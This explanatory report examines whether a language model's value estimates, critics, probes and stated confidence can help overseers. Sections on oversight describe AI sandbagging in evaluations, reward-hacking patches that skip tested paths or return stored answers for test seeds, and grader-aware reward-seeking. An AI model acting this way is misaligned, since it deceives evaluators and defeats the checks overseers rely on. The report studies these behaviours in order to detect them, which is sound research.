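# Reading a language model's own estimate of its success as an oversight signal

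## What is a value estimate, and why would an overseer want to read one?

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from scores on its own attempts, the value of a situation is the score the system can expect from that point on. For a language model, which writes its answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), the value at each token is the chance that the finished answer will earn a good score. A value estimate approximates that chance before the answer is complete. It may come from a second model trained to predict scores, from the model's own reply when asked how likely it is to succeed, or from the numbers the model computes internally as it writes.

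An overseer here means a developer, an evaluator or another program that has to check the model's work. An overseer can read the model's answer and often the reasoning before it, but these may not show whether the model was doing its best, or whether it was trying to solve the problem or only to get a high score. If the model also has an internal estimate of its own success, and if someone can read it, the overseer gains evidence that does not depend on the model's choice of words.

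### Policy, reward and value

To describe text generation in reinforcement learning terms, researchers treat the model as a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible next actions. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives the usual construction, in which the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action is the next token. Each new token extends the text, so the current state and the chosen token fully determine the next state. The reward is zero until the model emits the marker that ends its answer, when the whole answer receives a score. One complete attempt is called a rollout.

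The score comes from a grader, which can be anything that assigns the reward, such as a test suite for a program, a comparison with a known answer, or a separate model that imitates human ratings. Much recent training relies on automatic checks. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that for many tasks a good path to the solution is hard to demonstrate, but a program can check the result. The model tries a problem, usually several times, the grader marks each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the tokens of successful attempts more probable. The model isn't shown which steps were good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as domains where such checks exist, but acknowledges that an answer can pass the check and still be wrong.

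Value puts a number on an attempt while it is still under way. For a partial answer s and a final reward R,

V(s) = E[R | s],

where the average runs over all the ways in which the model might finish from s, each weighted by its probability. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) uses this form without any discounting, so that a reward at the end of a long answer counts as much as one at the end of a short answer. If the grader awards only 1 or 0, the average is a probability. V(s) is then the chance that a continuation from s succeeds, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, spell out.

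The definition ties value to a particular model. The same half-finished proof has a higher value for a strong prover than for a weak one, and training that improves the model raises the value of the same text. A draft that contains a mistake can still have a high value if the model usually catches its mistakes, so value does not measure whether the text so far is correct.

Take a model that has written half of a proof. To measure the value at that point, a researcher has the model finish the proof eight separate times and grades the results. Five of the eight succeed, so V is 5/8, or 0.625. The model then writes its next paragraph, and the researcher repeats the exercise from the new stopping point. Now two of eight succeed, and V is 0.25. The change from one step to the next is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

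TD error = V(after) − V(before) = 0.25 − 0.625 = −0.375.

The paragraph lowered the value estimate. At the last step of an attempt, the actual reward replaces V(after), so the TD errors from any point on add up to the final reward minus the value at that point. If this attempt fails, the final reward is 0, so the TD errors after the paragraph must add up to −0.25, and those from the halfway point on to −0.625. TD errors thus divide the outcome of an attempt among its steps.

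Wang and colleagues show that value follows Bayes' rule as the text grows, with each new piece of text serving as evidence about success. The odds of success after new text equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the text's probability in successful continuations to its probability in failing ones. In the proof, the paragraph lowers the odds from 5:3 to 1:3, so the model is five times as likely to write it in an attempt that fails as in one that succeeds. A paragraph that is equally likely in both cases does not change the value, however clever it looks.

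With only eight attempts, the standard error on 5/8 is about 0.17, and the drop of 0.375 is only about 1.6 times its own standard error, so a careful researcher would want more continuations before attributing the drop to the paragraph. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, estimated the value at each paragraph break in the same way, and analyzed TD errors only for paragraphs where the value moved by more than 0.3. A single step in a real solution can change the value much more than the one in the example. In one solution that Wang and colleagues examined, the model correctly derived that the square of sin x is zero but then concluded that x = 0 is the only solution, omitting every other multiple of π, and the value fell by 0.992. A correct step in a counting argument raised the value by 0.430.

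Having the model continue many times from the same point and grading the results comes closest to the definition of value, but it takes a lot of compute and requires a grader. An overseer with a trustworthy grader for live work could wait and grade the answer instead. Researchers therefore look for estimates that take less compute and don't require grading live work, using critics (models trained to predict the reward of another model's attempts), the model's own statements or its hidden states.

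### Hidden states, probes and scores

At every token, each layer of a language model computes a hidden state, which is a vector of often several thousand numbers. Later layers build on it, and the model uses the last layer's hidden state to choose the next token. For instance, when a model has just read a question about the capital of Australia, it hasn't written any of the answer yet, so whatever it has worked out about the question and the answer has to be in these vectors.

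A probe is a small predictor that takes a hidden state as its input. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. For a yes-or-no question, it then converts the total into a probability, usually with the logistic function. Suppose the hidden state is (2, −1), and the probe has learned the weights (1, 0.5) and a constant of −0.5. The total is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, which the logistic function converts into a probability of 0.73. To find the weights and the constant, a researcher collects many hidden states, labels each with what happened afterwards, and fits the probe to the labels. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used hidden states recorded after the model had read a question but before it had written anything to predict whether its answer would be right. Some researchers, including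 Xu and colleagues, use a small neural network instead of a weighted sum.

A probe's high accuracy shows that information can be decoded from a model, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, warns that the information may be left over from earlier processing and have no effect on later computation. *What do your logits know?* (2026) also distinguishes information that is available from information that the model uses. A probe for success might predict it from a question's topic, because some topics are harder than others, even if the model uses no estimate of its success.

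Steering addresses that gap by adding a chosen direction to the hidden state while the model is running and observing what changes. If the hidden state is (2, −1), adding the direction (1, 0) at a strength of 3 changes it to (5, −1). If the direction serves as an estimate of success, steering along it should make the model act as though things were going well, for example by persisting with its approach instead of starting over. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) ran this kind of test in *The Value Axis*, using a direction they had found in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In ablation, the experimenter instead removes a direction, or sets chosen coordinates to zero, and looks for what the model can no longer do. Both methods can mislead when the change is large enough to damage the model in general, so good experiments also make changes of the same size along random directions.

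Researchers mostly measure how good an estimate is by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose a probe scores three successful attempts 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two failed attempts 0.6 and 0.2. The success has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

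AUROC depends only on how the estimates rank the attempts. Estimates are calibrated if they match actual success rates, so that about 80% of the attempts scored at 0.8 succeed. Halving every score in the example above leaves the AUROC at 0.83, but an attempt that should score 0.9 now scores 0.45. The ranking is enough for choosing the best of several drafts. An overseer who wants to say that a model expected to succeed needs something closer to calibration, because that claim is about the level of the estimate.

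### The task, the grader and what the model represents

So far "success" has meant that the grader awards a 1, but developers want the model to do the intended task. Suppose the grader in the proof example accepts any text whose last line states the theorem, and only four of the eight continuations from the halfway point are valid proofs. The value is still 0.625, because value is defined by reward, but the chance that the model will prove the theorem is 0.5. What the model itself represents is a third quantity, which may track acceptance by the grader, real success, both separately, or neither. Discussions of "the model's confidence" often conflate these three quantities, and conclusions about oversight depend on which one is meant.

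Software gives the clearest cases of tests rewarding wrong work. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined a public set of coding attempts used to train a coding agent. Each attempt was in the set because its patch passed the task's tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches alongside the reference fix, and 19.4% behaved differently from it on a case mentioned in the task description. Many of the differences were harmless. A language model reviewed them and judged that 6.9% of the 873 patches were wrong fixes that the tests had rewarded. This figure is rough, because other reviews put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%, and all the reviewers were models. One of the wrong patches skips its work whenever it is given the exact path that the test checks. Another checks for the random seeds that the test uses and returns answers from a stored table.

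The grader accepts the patch that skips the tested path, although the task remains undone. Neither fact shows what the model represented as it wrote the patch. If a probe had read 0.9 at the time, that number would not by itself show whether the model had an accurate estimate of acceptance or a badly overconfident estimate of correctness.

Not every such patch is a cheat. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models on short Python problems with about three tests each, and checked the grader's verdicts against a separate suite of roughly a hundred extra tests per problem. In the main experiment, 8.82% of the rewarded attempts failed the extra tests. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 of these failures and found that a little under half contained wrong code. In most of the rest, the extra tests were at fault. For example, one test for the length of the longest run of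 capital letters had 0 as the expected answer for "Aaa", where the right answer is 1. The wrong programs read as honest attempts with bugs, and the models produced the same wrong outputs before this training. A stricter test suite is therefore a better but still imperfect proxy for the task.

Errors of this sort also do not average out as random noise would. A weak test suite, for example, accepts the same wrong program every time. An estimator that learned to predict such a grader's verdicts perfectly would confidently predict reward for the wrong program, and its prediction would be correct under the definition of value.

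It is reasonable to look for one signal in a model that follows the truth and another that follows what the grader will accept. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap*, a 2025 study of multiple-choice questions, trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the model's choice. It found both kinds of information in the hidden states, and the two diverged. This is only partial support, because the study looked at answers rather than rewards, and a probe that finds the correct option may rely on information the model doesn't act on.

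### What an overseer hopes to learn

Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability, usually in an evaluation. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model read in its instructions that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. It scored lower than it did without that instruction, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that hides such a capability may be deployed with fewer safeguards than it should have.

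It is hard to tell a model that is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, from one that lacks the ability. Taylor and colleagues, who work mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, could tell the difference in their experiments because they had built the sandbagging models themselves. They trained models to underperform unless a password appeared in the prompt, and required the password to raise the score on some task by at least ten percentage points. Outside such experiments, evaluators have no password to test with. *Propensities Please* (2026) argues that the problem arises because sandbagging is relative to a capability that the evaluator may not know.

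A model's answers alone can occasionally reveal that it is sandbagging. Guessing on a test with four options per question would score about 25%, so someone who scores 5% must know many of the right answers in order to avoid them. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform shifted towards certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, and the below-chance pattern did not appear.

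The other worry begins with reward hacking, which is earning a high score without doing the intended task. Reward hacking is common in current models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a finding by METR, which tests frontier models, that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at one early set of coding tasks. One possible cause is reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines this as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide what it does. A model can hack without being reward-seeking if training has reinforced a habit that happens to fool the tests. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeking model has no need to hack and produces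 the same outputs as a model that cares only about the task.

This makes reward-seeking hard to see from outside. Højmark and colleagues add that the trait can depend on context, so a model may track its grader on coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation. The trait can also be present without appearing in the model's output. They cite Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which found that a monitor on the hidden states of Claude Opus 4.8 picked up signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

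A model's internal estimate of its success might help an overseer detect both problems. If the model expects to succeed and then fails, it may be holding back. If it expects reward for work it represents as wrong, it may be trying to satisfy the grader rather than do the task correctly.

Failure after a high value estimate doesn't prove that a model failed on purpose. A model with a calibrated estimate of 0.9 still fails one time in ten, and an overconfident one fails more often with no intention to deceive. A model can also fail on purpose without a high estimate. V(s) is the reward to expect if the model carries on as it usually does, so if the model is set on giving a wrong answer, an accurate estimate is close to zero and the failure matches it. To catch a sandbagger, the overseer needs an estimate of what the model could achieve if it tried. This differs from value and may not be present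 in the hidden states. Catching a model that pursues the grader's approval over correctness requires two readings of the same attempt, one of expected reward and one of correctness. Even a gap between them can be innocent, as when a model has run out of ideas and submits a flawed program that it predicts will pass the weak tests.

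## What do the critics used in training know?

Some training methods produce a running estimate of expected reward as a by-product. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind most early training of language models on human feedback, trains a critic alongside the model. At every token, the critic predicts the reward the attempt will earn. An overseer could in principle keep the critic after training and run it while the deployed model works. Whether that would help depends on how accurate the critic is and what its estimate measures.

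### How PPO uses a critic

*T1* (2026), a method for training agents that work in a computer terminal, follows the usual design. The critic is a second copy of the language model in which a value head (a layer that outputs a single number) replaces the layer that predicts the next token. Like the policy, it receives the prompt and the tokens so far, and it outputs one value estimate per token.

Training adjusts the critic to minimize the mean squared error between its prediction V(sₜ) and a target Gₜ:

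L = average over t of (V(sₜ) − Gₜ)².

In the simplest setup, the critic's target at every token is the final reward R. A failed attempt of 5,000 tokens therefore supplies 5,000 targets of 0, even for its good steps. The critic can still learn probabilities from these targets because it trains on many attempts. If six in ten attempts that pass through similar text succeed, the prediction with the smallest average error is 0.6. The *TPPO* paper points out that value depends on the policy, so this figure changes as training updates the policy.

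PPO then turns the predictions into an advantage for each token, which measures how much better or worse things went than the critic expected. One option is to subtract the prediction from the final reward, R − V(sₜ). Another is to use only the token's own TD error. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) covers both, and everything in between, by adding up the TD errors δ from the token to the end of the attempt with shrinking weights:

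Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

In the half-finished proof from the previous section, the value fell from 0.625 to 0.25 over one paragraph. Suppose a critic predicts these values and the proof fails after one more paragraph. If each paragraph counts as one step, the TD errors are −0.375 and −0.25. The advantage of the first paragraph is then −0.375 if λ is 0, −0.5 if λ is 0.5, and −0.625 if λ is 1. A lower λ gives more weight to the critic's later predictions, which makes the advantage less noisy but makes the update more sensitive to the critic's mistakes.

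Finally, PPO raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of tokens with negative ones, while limiting how far each update can move the policy. Subtracting the critic's prediction gives a success on an easy problem less weight than a success on a hard one. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), language-model training uses critics only to reduce noise in this way.

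The finished model doesn't need the critic, so developers normally discard it. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, take advantage of this by giving the critic information that the policy never receives, such as the reference answer to a mathematics problem. This made the critic more accurate in their tests. Such a critic can also assign a low value to an attempt because it conflicts with the reference answer, even when nothing available to the policy reveals the mistake.

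### How accurate critics are on long reasoning

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) compares a critic's predictions with measured success rates. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and had it finish each partial solution 256 times to see how often it succeeded. Early in training, few of the critic's predictions came within 0.05 of the measured rate, and the share rose only to about 65%. The critic often gave high values to states from which the model nearly always failed, and low values to promising ones. For most of training, it picked the best of five sampled next steps hardly more often than chance. The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution. The researchers suspect that early steps resemble the training data closely enough for memorization to work, while later steps vary too much.

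The VinePPO method drops the critic and estimates each value from nine fresh continuations. Those estimates were within 0.05 of the measured value 70% to 90% of the time.

This critic had looked good on explained variance, the standard measure that developers monitor. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the targets that the predictions account for, and this critic's was between 0.7 and 0.9. Much of a critic's explained variance can come from separating easy problems from hard ones, even if the critic can't tell a good step from a bad one. The measure can be even more misleading when the critic's own target uses a λ below 1, because the target then contains the critic's earlier predictions. Qi and colleagues observed explained variance close to 1 in such a run while the policy's training remained unstable. They also found that an ordinary value head, which has no built-in limits,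 can output values below 0 or above 1 even when the reward is always 0 or 1. An overseer therefore can't assume that the raw output is a probability.

A poor critic can damage a policy that reasons at length. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, traced one failure to how the critic was initialized. Developers often started the critic from a reward model, which was trained to score complete answers and gave lower scores to less complete text. If PPO treats these scores as values, the values rise as the answer grows, so steps get positive TD errors regardless of their quality. Early tokens have the most of these errors ahead of them, so they get the largest advantages. In the experiments, the policy's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

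The second problem Yuan and colleagues identified is that the customary λ of 0.95 weakens the reward signal with every token between the reward and the token being judged. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, and *VAPO* (2025), a later paper from the same company, ByteDance, puts the remaining weight at about 0.006 after only 100.

Their remedy, VC-PPO, trains the critic on attempts from a frozen policy before the main training, and sets λ to 1 for the critic's targets while keeping a lower λ for the policy. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), plain PPO reached 5.6%, pretraining the critic alone raised this to 29.4%, and both changes together gave 41.9%. *VAPO* added further changes and reported a score of 60 on the 2024 examination, against 5 for plain PPO and 11 for a version without critic pretraining. These scores measure the policy, so they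 show that a bad critic can ruin training, but not how accurate the improved critics were.

More recent measurements suggest that critics are better at judging whole attempts than at finding the step where an attempt went wrong. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimated values at 19 points in each of 64 answers, using 128 to 256 continuations per point. The measured value often jumped from one point to the next while the critic's prediction barely moved, or sometimes moved in the wrong direction. As training went on, the critic got better at separating successful answers from failed ones, but its predictions varied less within each answer.

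The loss function helps to explain this flatness. With the same target R at every token, the average squared error for one answer splits into two parts:

average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (vₜ − v̄)²,

where vₜ is the prediction at token t and v̄ is the mean prediction. The second part penalizes any variation within the answer. Suppose an answer succeeds after passing through a bad patch, and the critic predicts 0.9 before the patch and 0.1 during it. Its average squared error is 0.41. A critic that predicts 0.5 at both points has an error of only 0.25, although it missed the danger. Over enough attempts the true values still give the lowest error, but a network with limited data may not get there. Li and colleagues found that neighbouring tokens, whose text is almost identical, also push the critic in nearly the same direction, which tends to even out its predictions. When they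 trained the critic on only three or four well-separated positions per answer, its squared error fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through an answer.

### Training without a critic

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) replaces the critic with a simple average. The policy makes a group of attempts at the same prompt, and each attempt gets the advantage

A = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

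If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Every token of a successful attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73, and every token of a failed one gets about −0.58, including tokens in good steps. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

The group mean estimates value only at the prompt. The training program computes it and then discards it, and no network learns to predict it. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model, succeeded with GRPO. Their reasons included the critics' unreliable value estimates, more complex code and heavy memory use. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Kazemnejad and colleagues put the memory for the critic and its optimizer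 at 112 gigabytes. Many current models therefore never had a critic that an overseer could have kept.

Critics have since come back into partial use. *S3AC* (2026) lists methods that train large models with PPO on a single attempt per prompt, which is attractive when each attempt is a long agent task that takes a lot of compute. Across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, Wei and colleagues found that PPO generally did better when each update used few attempts, while GRPO matched or beat it with larger batches. In their terminal tasks, GRPO matched PPO only at 2,048 attempts per update. Whether a model has a critic therefore depends largely on how much compute training takes.

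### A probe in place of the critic

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) introduces POISE, a method that gets a value estimate from the policy itself. It uses a small probe, a linear regression on numbers that the policy has already computed. For Qwen3-4B, there are 5,123 of these numbers: the average hidden state over the last ten tokens of the prompt, the average over the last ten tokens of the reasoning, and three measures of entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens.

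At each update, the policy makes two independent attempts at every prompt. The probe learns to predict the reward of one attempt from the hidden states and entropy of the other. It trains on a store of recent attempts to keep up with the changing policy. The algorithm uses the probe's prediction as the baseline, which it subtracts from the reward to get the advantage. POISE computes the baseline for each attempt from the hidden states of the other.

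The crossing is necessary because a baseline is supposed to reduce noise without changing what the policy learns on average. For an attempt y at prompt x, the update follows

(R − b) ∇log π(y|x),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes y, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's weights, and b is the baseline. The baseline does no harm if b ∇log π(y|x) averages to zero. If b is independent of which attempt y the policy happened to write, its average can be taken outside the sum, and what remains is

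Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities of all possible attempts always add up to 1.

This argument fails if b depends on y. If a probe read an attempt's own hidden states and predicted its reward perfectly, b would equal R every time, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would stop learning. Using the second attempt avoids this problem because, given the prompt, it carries no information about the first. A PPO critic keeps b independent of the token being scored by using only the text before it. In mathematics training, full POISE raised the average score from 25.8 to 50.1, while a version that took each baseline from the same attempt reached 40.7.

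Choi and colleagues compared the probe with a separate critic as large as the policy. They checked the predictions of both against the success rate over eight attempts at each new prompt. The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured success for two of the four models they tested.

| Dataset | Qwen3-4B, critic | Qwen3-4B, probe | GPT-OSS-120B, critic | GPT-OSS-120B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
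| DAPO-Math (mathematics) | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| AceCoder (coding) | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| ToolDial (tool use) | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| IF-RLVR (following instructions) | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

The probe had a higher correlation than the critic in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and a lower average error in 16. For Qwen3-4B on DAPO-Math, the probe's average error was 0.14, compared with 0.26 for the critic.

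However, the comparison favours the probe. This critic received only the prompt, while the probe also received data from a complete attempt. Both were trained on 4,096 examples, which is few for a full-size network. In a separate test on Qwen3-4B, a probe that used only the prompt's hidden states had a correlation of 0.57, against 0.82 for one that used the reasoning's hidden states. Much of the probe's lead therefore seems to come from access to an attempt.

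A fairer test compared complete training runs using POISE with runs using a PPO critic that predicted a value at every token. POISE scored slightly higher, averaging 58.1 against 57.2 over 17 benchmarks for Qwen3-4B, and 49.9 against 49.3 for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. These small margins don't establish that the probe is the better estimator, but it worked with a tiny fraction of the critic's compute.

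An overseer should read the probe's output as an estimate of how often the policy succeeds at this prompt, not whether the current attempt is correct, because the probe is trained to predict the reward of a different attempt. POISE uses this estimate only as a baseline, so the policy gains nothing by raising it. The policy would gain by raising it if the estimate were used as the reward.

### Critics that write and models that score steps

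A standard critic has to produce its estimate in a single pass through the network. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that this is too little computation for some value functions, however large the critic is. In their experiments, critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters had similar errors when predicting the success of one fixed policy, and the results varied widely between repeated runs.

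Their alternative, GenAC, writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10 for the chance of success. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent success rate, with instructions to look for progress, errors and confusion in the partial solution. The critic first learns from examples of such reasoning by GPT-5, a much stronger model, and then from the outcomes of attempts. It predicted value more accurately than standard critics, and its accuracy improved with size. GPT-5 itself estimated value poorly when it had too little information about the policy. The critic has to follow the mathematics and also judge whether this particular model will finish the solution.

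A written critique gives an overseer something to check, but unlike a bare number, it can describe faults that don't exist. OpenAI's CriticGPT, presented in 2024, learned to criticize code partly from programs into which people had inserted bugs. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model reported fewer of these false bugs than the model did alone. Outcome-based training, such as GenAC's second stage, doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because a critic can correctly predict failure and still blame a sound step.

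Process reward models score each step of a solution, and training uses these scores as rewards. Shan and colleagues describe models that learn from human annotators' labels, models that learn from labels based on continuations from each step, and newer versions that learn from final outcomes alone. The source of the labels affects what a score means. An annotator can mark a step as wrong even if the model would later correct it. A label based on continuations records how often a model went on to succeed from that step, so it is a value estimate.

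Shan and colleagues say that process reward models often generalize poorly to new problems. They also consider these models highly vulnerable to reward hacking, because the models stay fixed while the policy learns what they reward. Critics are less vulnerable. When λ is 1, a critic's prediction serves only as a baseline, so its mistakes only add noise to the update. When λ is lower, its mistakes can also bias the update.

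### What a critic can tell an overseer

A critic predicts the reward the grader will give, including any it gives by mistake. An accurate critic should therefore assign a high value to the patch in Rajan's audit that skips the tested path, once the special case appears in the code. A second critic, trained on a stricter grader's verdicts, could give the same patch a low value, but only if the stricter grader catches such errors.

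A separate critic also doesn't show what the policy represents. It has its own weights and may rely on patterns that the policy doesn't use. In designs like that of Qi and colleagues, it may also rely on a reference answer. POISE comes closer because its probe uses the policy's own hidden states. Its results show that these states contain information about expected reward in models with up to 120 billion parameters. As with any probe, that doesn't show that the policy uses the information.

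A saved critic could still help detect sandbagging. Because it learned from the policy's attempts in training, its prediction at the prompt, before the model has written anything, reflects the reward the policy usually got on such tasks. If the model fails many similar tasks in an evaluation where the critic predicted success, the overseer has reason to test further. This would work only if the policy was trying during training and the evaluation resembles the training tasks. Tests of dangerous capabilities may not resemble them.

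## How well does a model judge its own chance of success when asked?

Asking the model takes less work than training a critic. It requires no second network and no access to hidden states, so it works even on a model available only through a chat window. The overseer can ask before the model starts, halfway through, or after it finishes.

### Ways of asking

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested two kinds of self-evaluation in models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one, called P(True), the model answers a question, then reads the question again with its answer attached and judges whether the answer is true. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to "true". On trivia, arithmetic, word problems and code, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones. It was well calibrated when the prompt included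 worked examples and less so without them. The models tended to find their own answers too plausible, and they judged an answer more accurately after reading several of their other attempts at the same question.

The researchers added an output head to the model and trained it to predict P(IK), short for "I know", which is the chance that the model will answer correctly, estimated from the question alone. This is close to a critic's estimate at the prompt. When the head was trained only on trivia, its predictions still separated the mathematics and coding questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong, but its probabilities on those questions were poorly calibrated. P(IK) rose when the prompt contained a relevant source text or a useful hint. To test whether the head had learned only how hard questions are in general, the researchers compared two models of similar ability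 trained on different data. Each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, which suggests that at least part of the estimate is specific to the model.

Both measures require access to the model's probabilities or weights. Many developers don't give outsiders this access, so researchers often ask the model to state its confidence, either as a number or as a phrase such as "almost certain". *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) also describes sampling several answers and measuring how often they agree, which gives a confidence without asking the model for one. If a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia in 14 of 20 attempts and Sydney in the other six, its confidence in Canberra is 0.7. Agreement is misleading when a model makes the same mistake every time. It is also hard to measure on long tasks, such as writing a program,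 because two correct programs may share almost no lines.

These methods estimate whether an answer is right, not whether a grader will accept it. But researchers need a reference answer or a test suite to check the estimates, so any grading errors affect the measured calibration.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states its confidence in each answer. A researcher sorts the answers into three bins by stated confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers in that bin that were correct.

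| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Medium | 30 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Low | 20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.185.

Published studies usually use ten bins. In this example the model is overconfident in two bins and underconfident in none, so the ECE equals the difference between its average confidence (0.745) and its accuracy (0.56).

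ECE has to be read together with AUROC, because a low ECE doesn't make a confidence useful. If the model had given a confidence of 0.56, its overall accuracy, for every answer, its ECE would be zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and an overseer would learn nothing about which answers to distrust.

### What reinforcement learning does to calibration

A pretrained model has learned only to predict text, which it can do well only if its probabilities match frequencies. Training on human feedback disturbs this match. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained this way looked miscalibrated, but that adjusting the temperature, a single setting that spreads out or concentrates a model's probabilities, corrected most of the problem on several tests. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed a similar effect on multiple-choice questions, where the pretrained model's probabilities matched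 its accuracy closely and the finished model's matched less well.

Training against automatic checks can also make a model more overconfident. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a reward of 1 or 0 treats a lucky guess the same as a well-founded answer, and penalizes a confident mistake no more than a hesitant one. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked this effect in Qwen3-8B during GRPO training. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98, and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The variance of the confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model was giving almost the same confidence for every answer.

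Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They tested the model on held-out questions of this kind and on six other datasets. The table compares the original model, a version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and a version trained with their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR).

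| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Ordinary training lowered the ECE on the task the model practised. The model remained overconfident, but it was right more often, so its accuracy moved closer to its confidence. But the AUROC of 0.50 means that its stated confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, the ECE rose.

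### Training a model to state its confidence accurately

RLCR asks the model for an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c = 1 for a correct answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)².

A correct answer with a stated confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at the same confidence but only −0.01 at a confidence of 0.1. It might seem that the model could do well by giving answers that are sure to be wrong and saying so. To see why it can't, let p be the chance that the answer is correct. The expected reward is then

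p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The second term is smallest when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. That leaves p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. Not every penalty for miscalibration favors the most likely answer. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that has an even chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certainly wrong, with a stated confidence of zero, scores 0.

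Damani and colleagues also trained separate predictors on the outputs of the ordinarily trained model. A second language model of the same size had an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66 on the practised task, slightly worse than RLCR. A linear probe on the last layer had an AUROC of only 0.55, though probes beat stated confidence in other experiments. The average probability of the answer's tokens had the highest AUROC, 0.72, but its ECE was 0.36. The ordinarily trained model therefore still had information about which answers were wrong that its stated confidence didn't convey.

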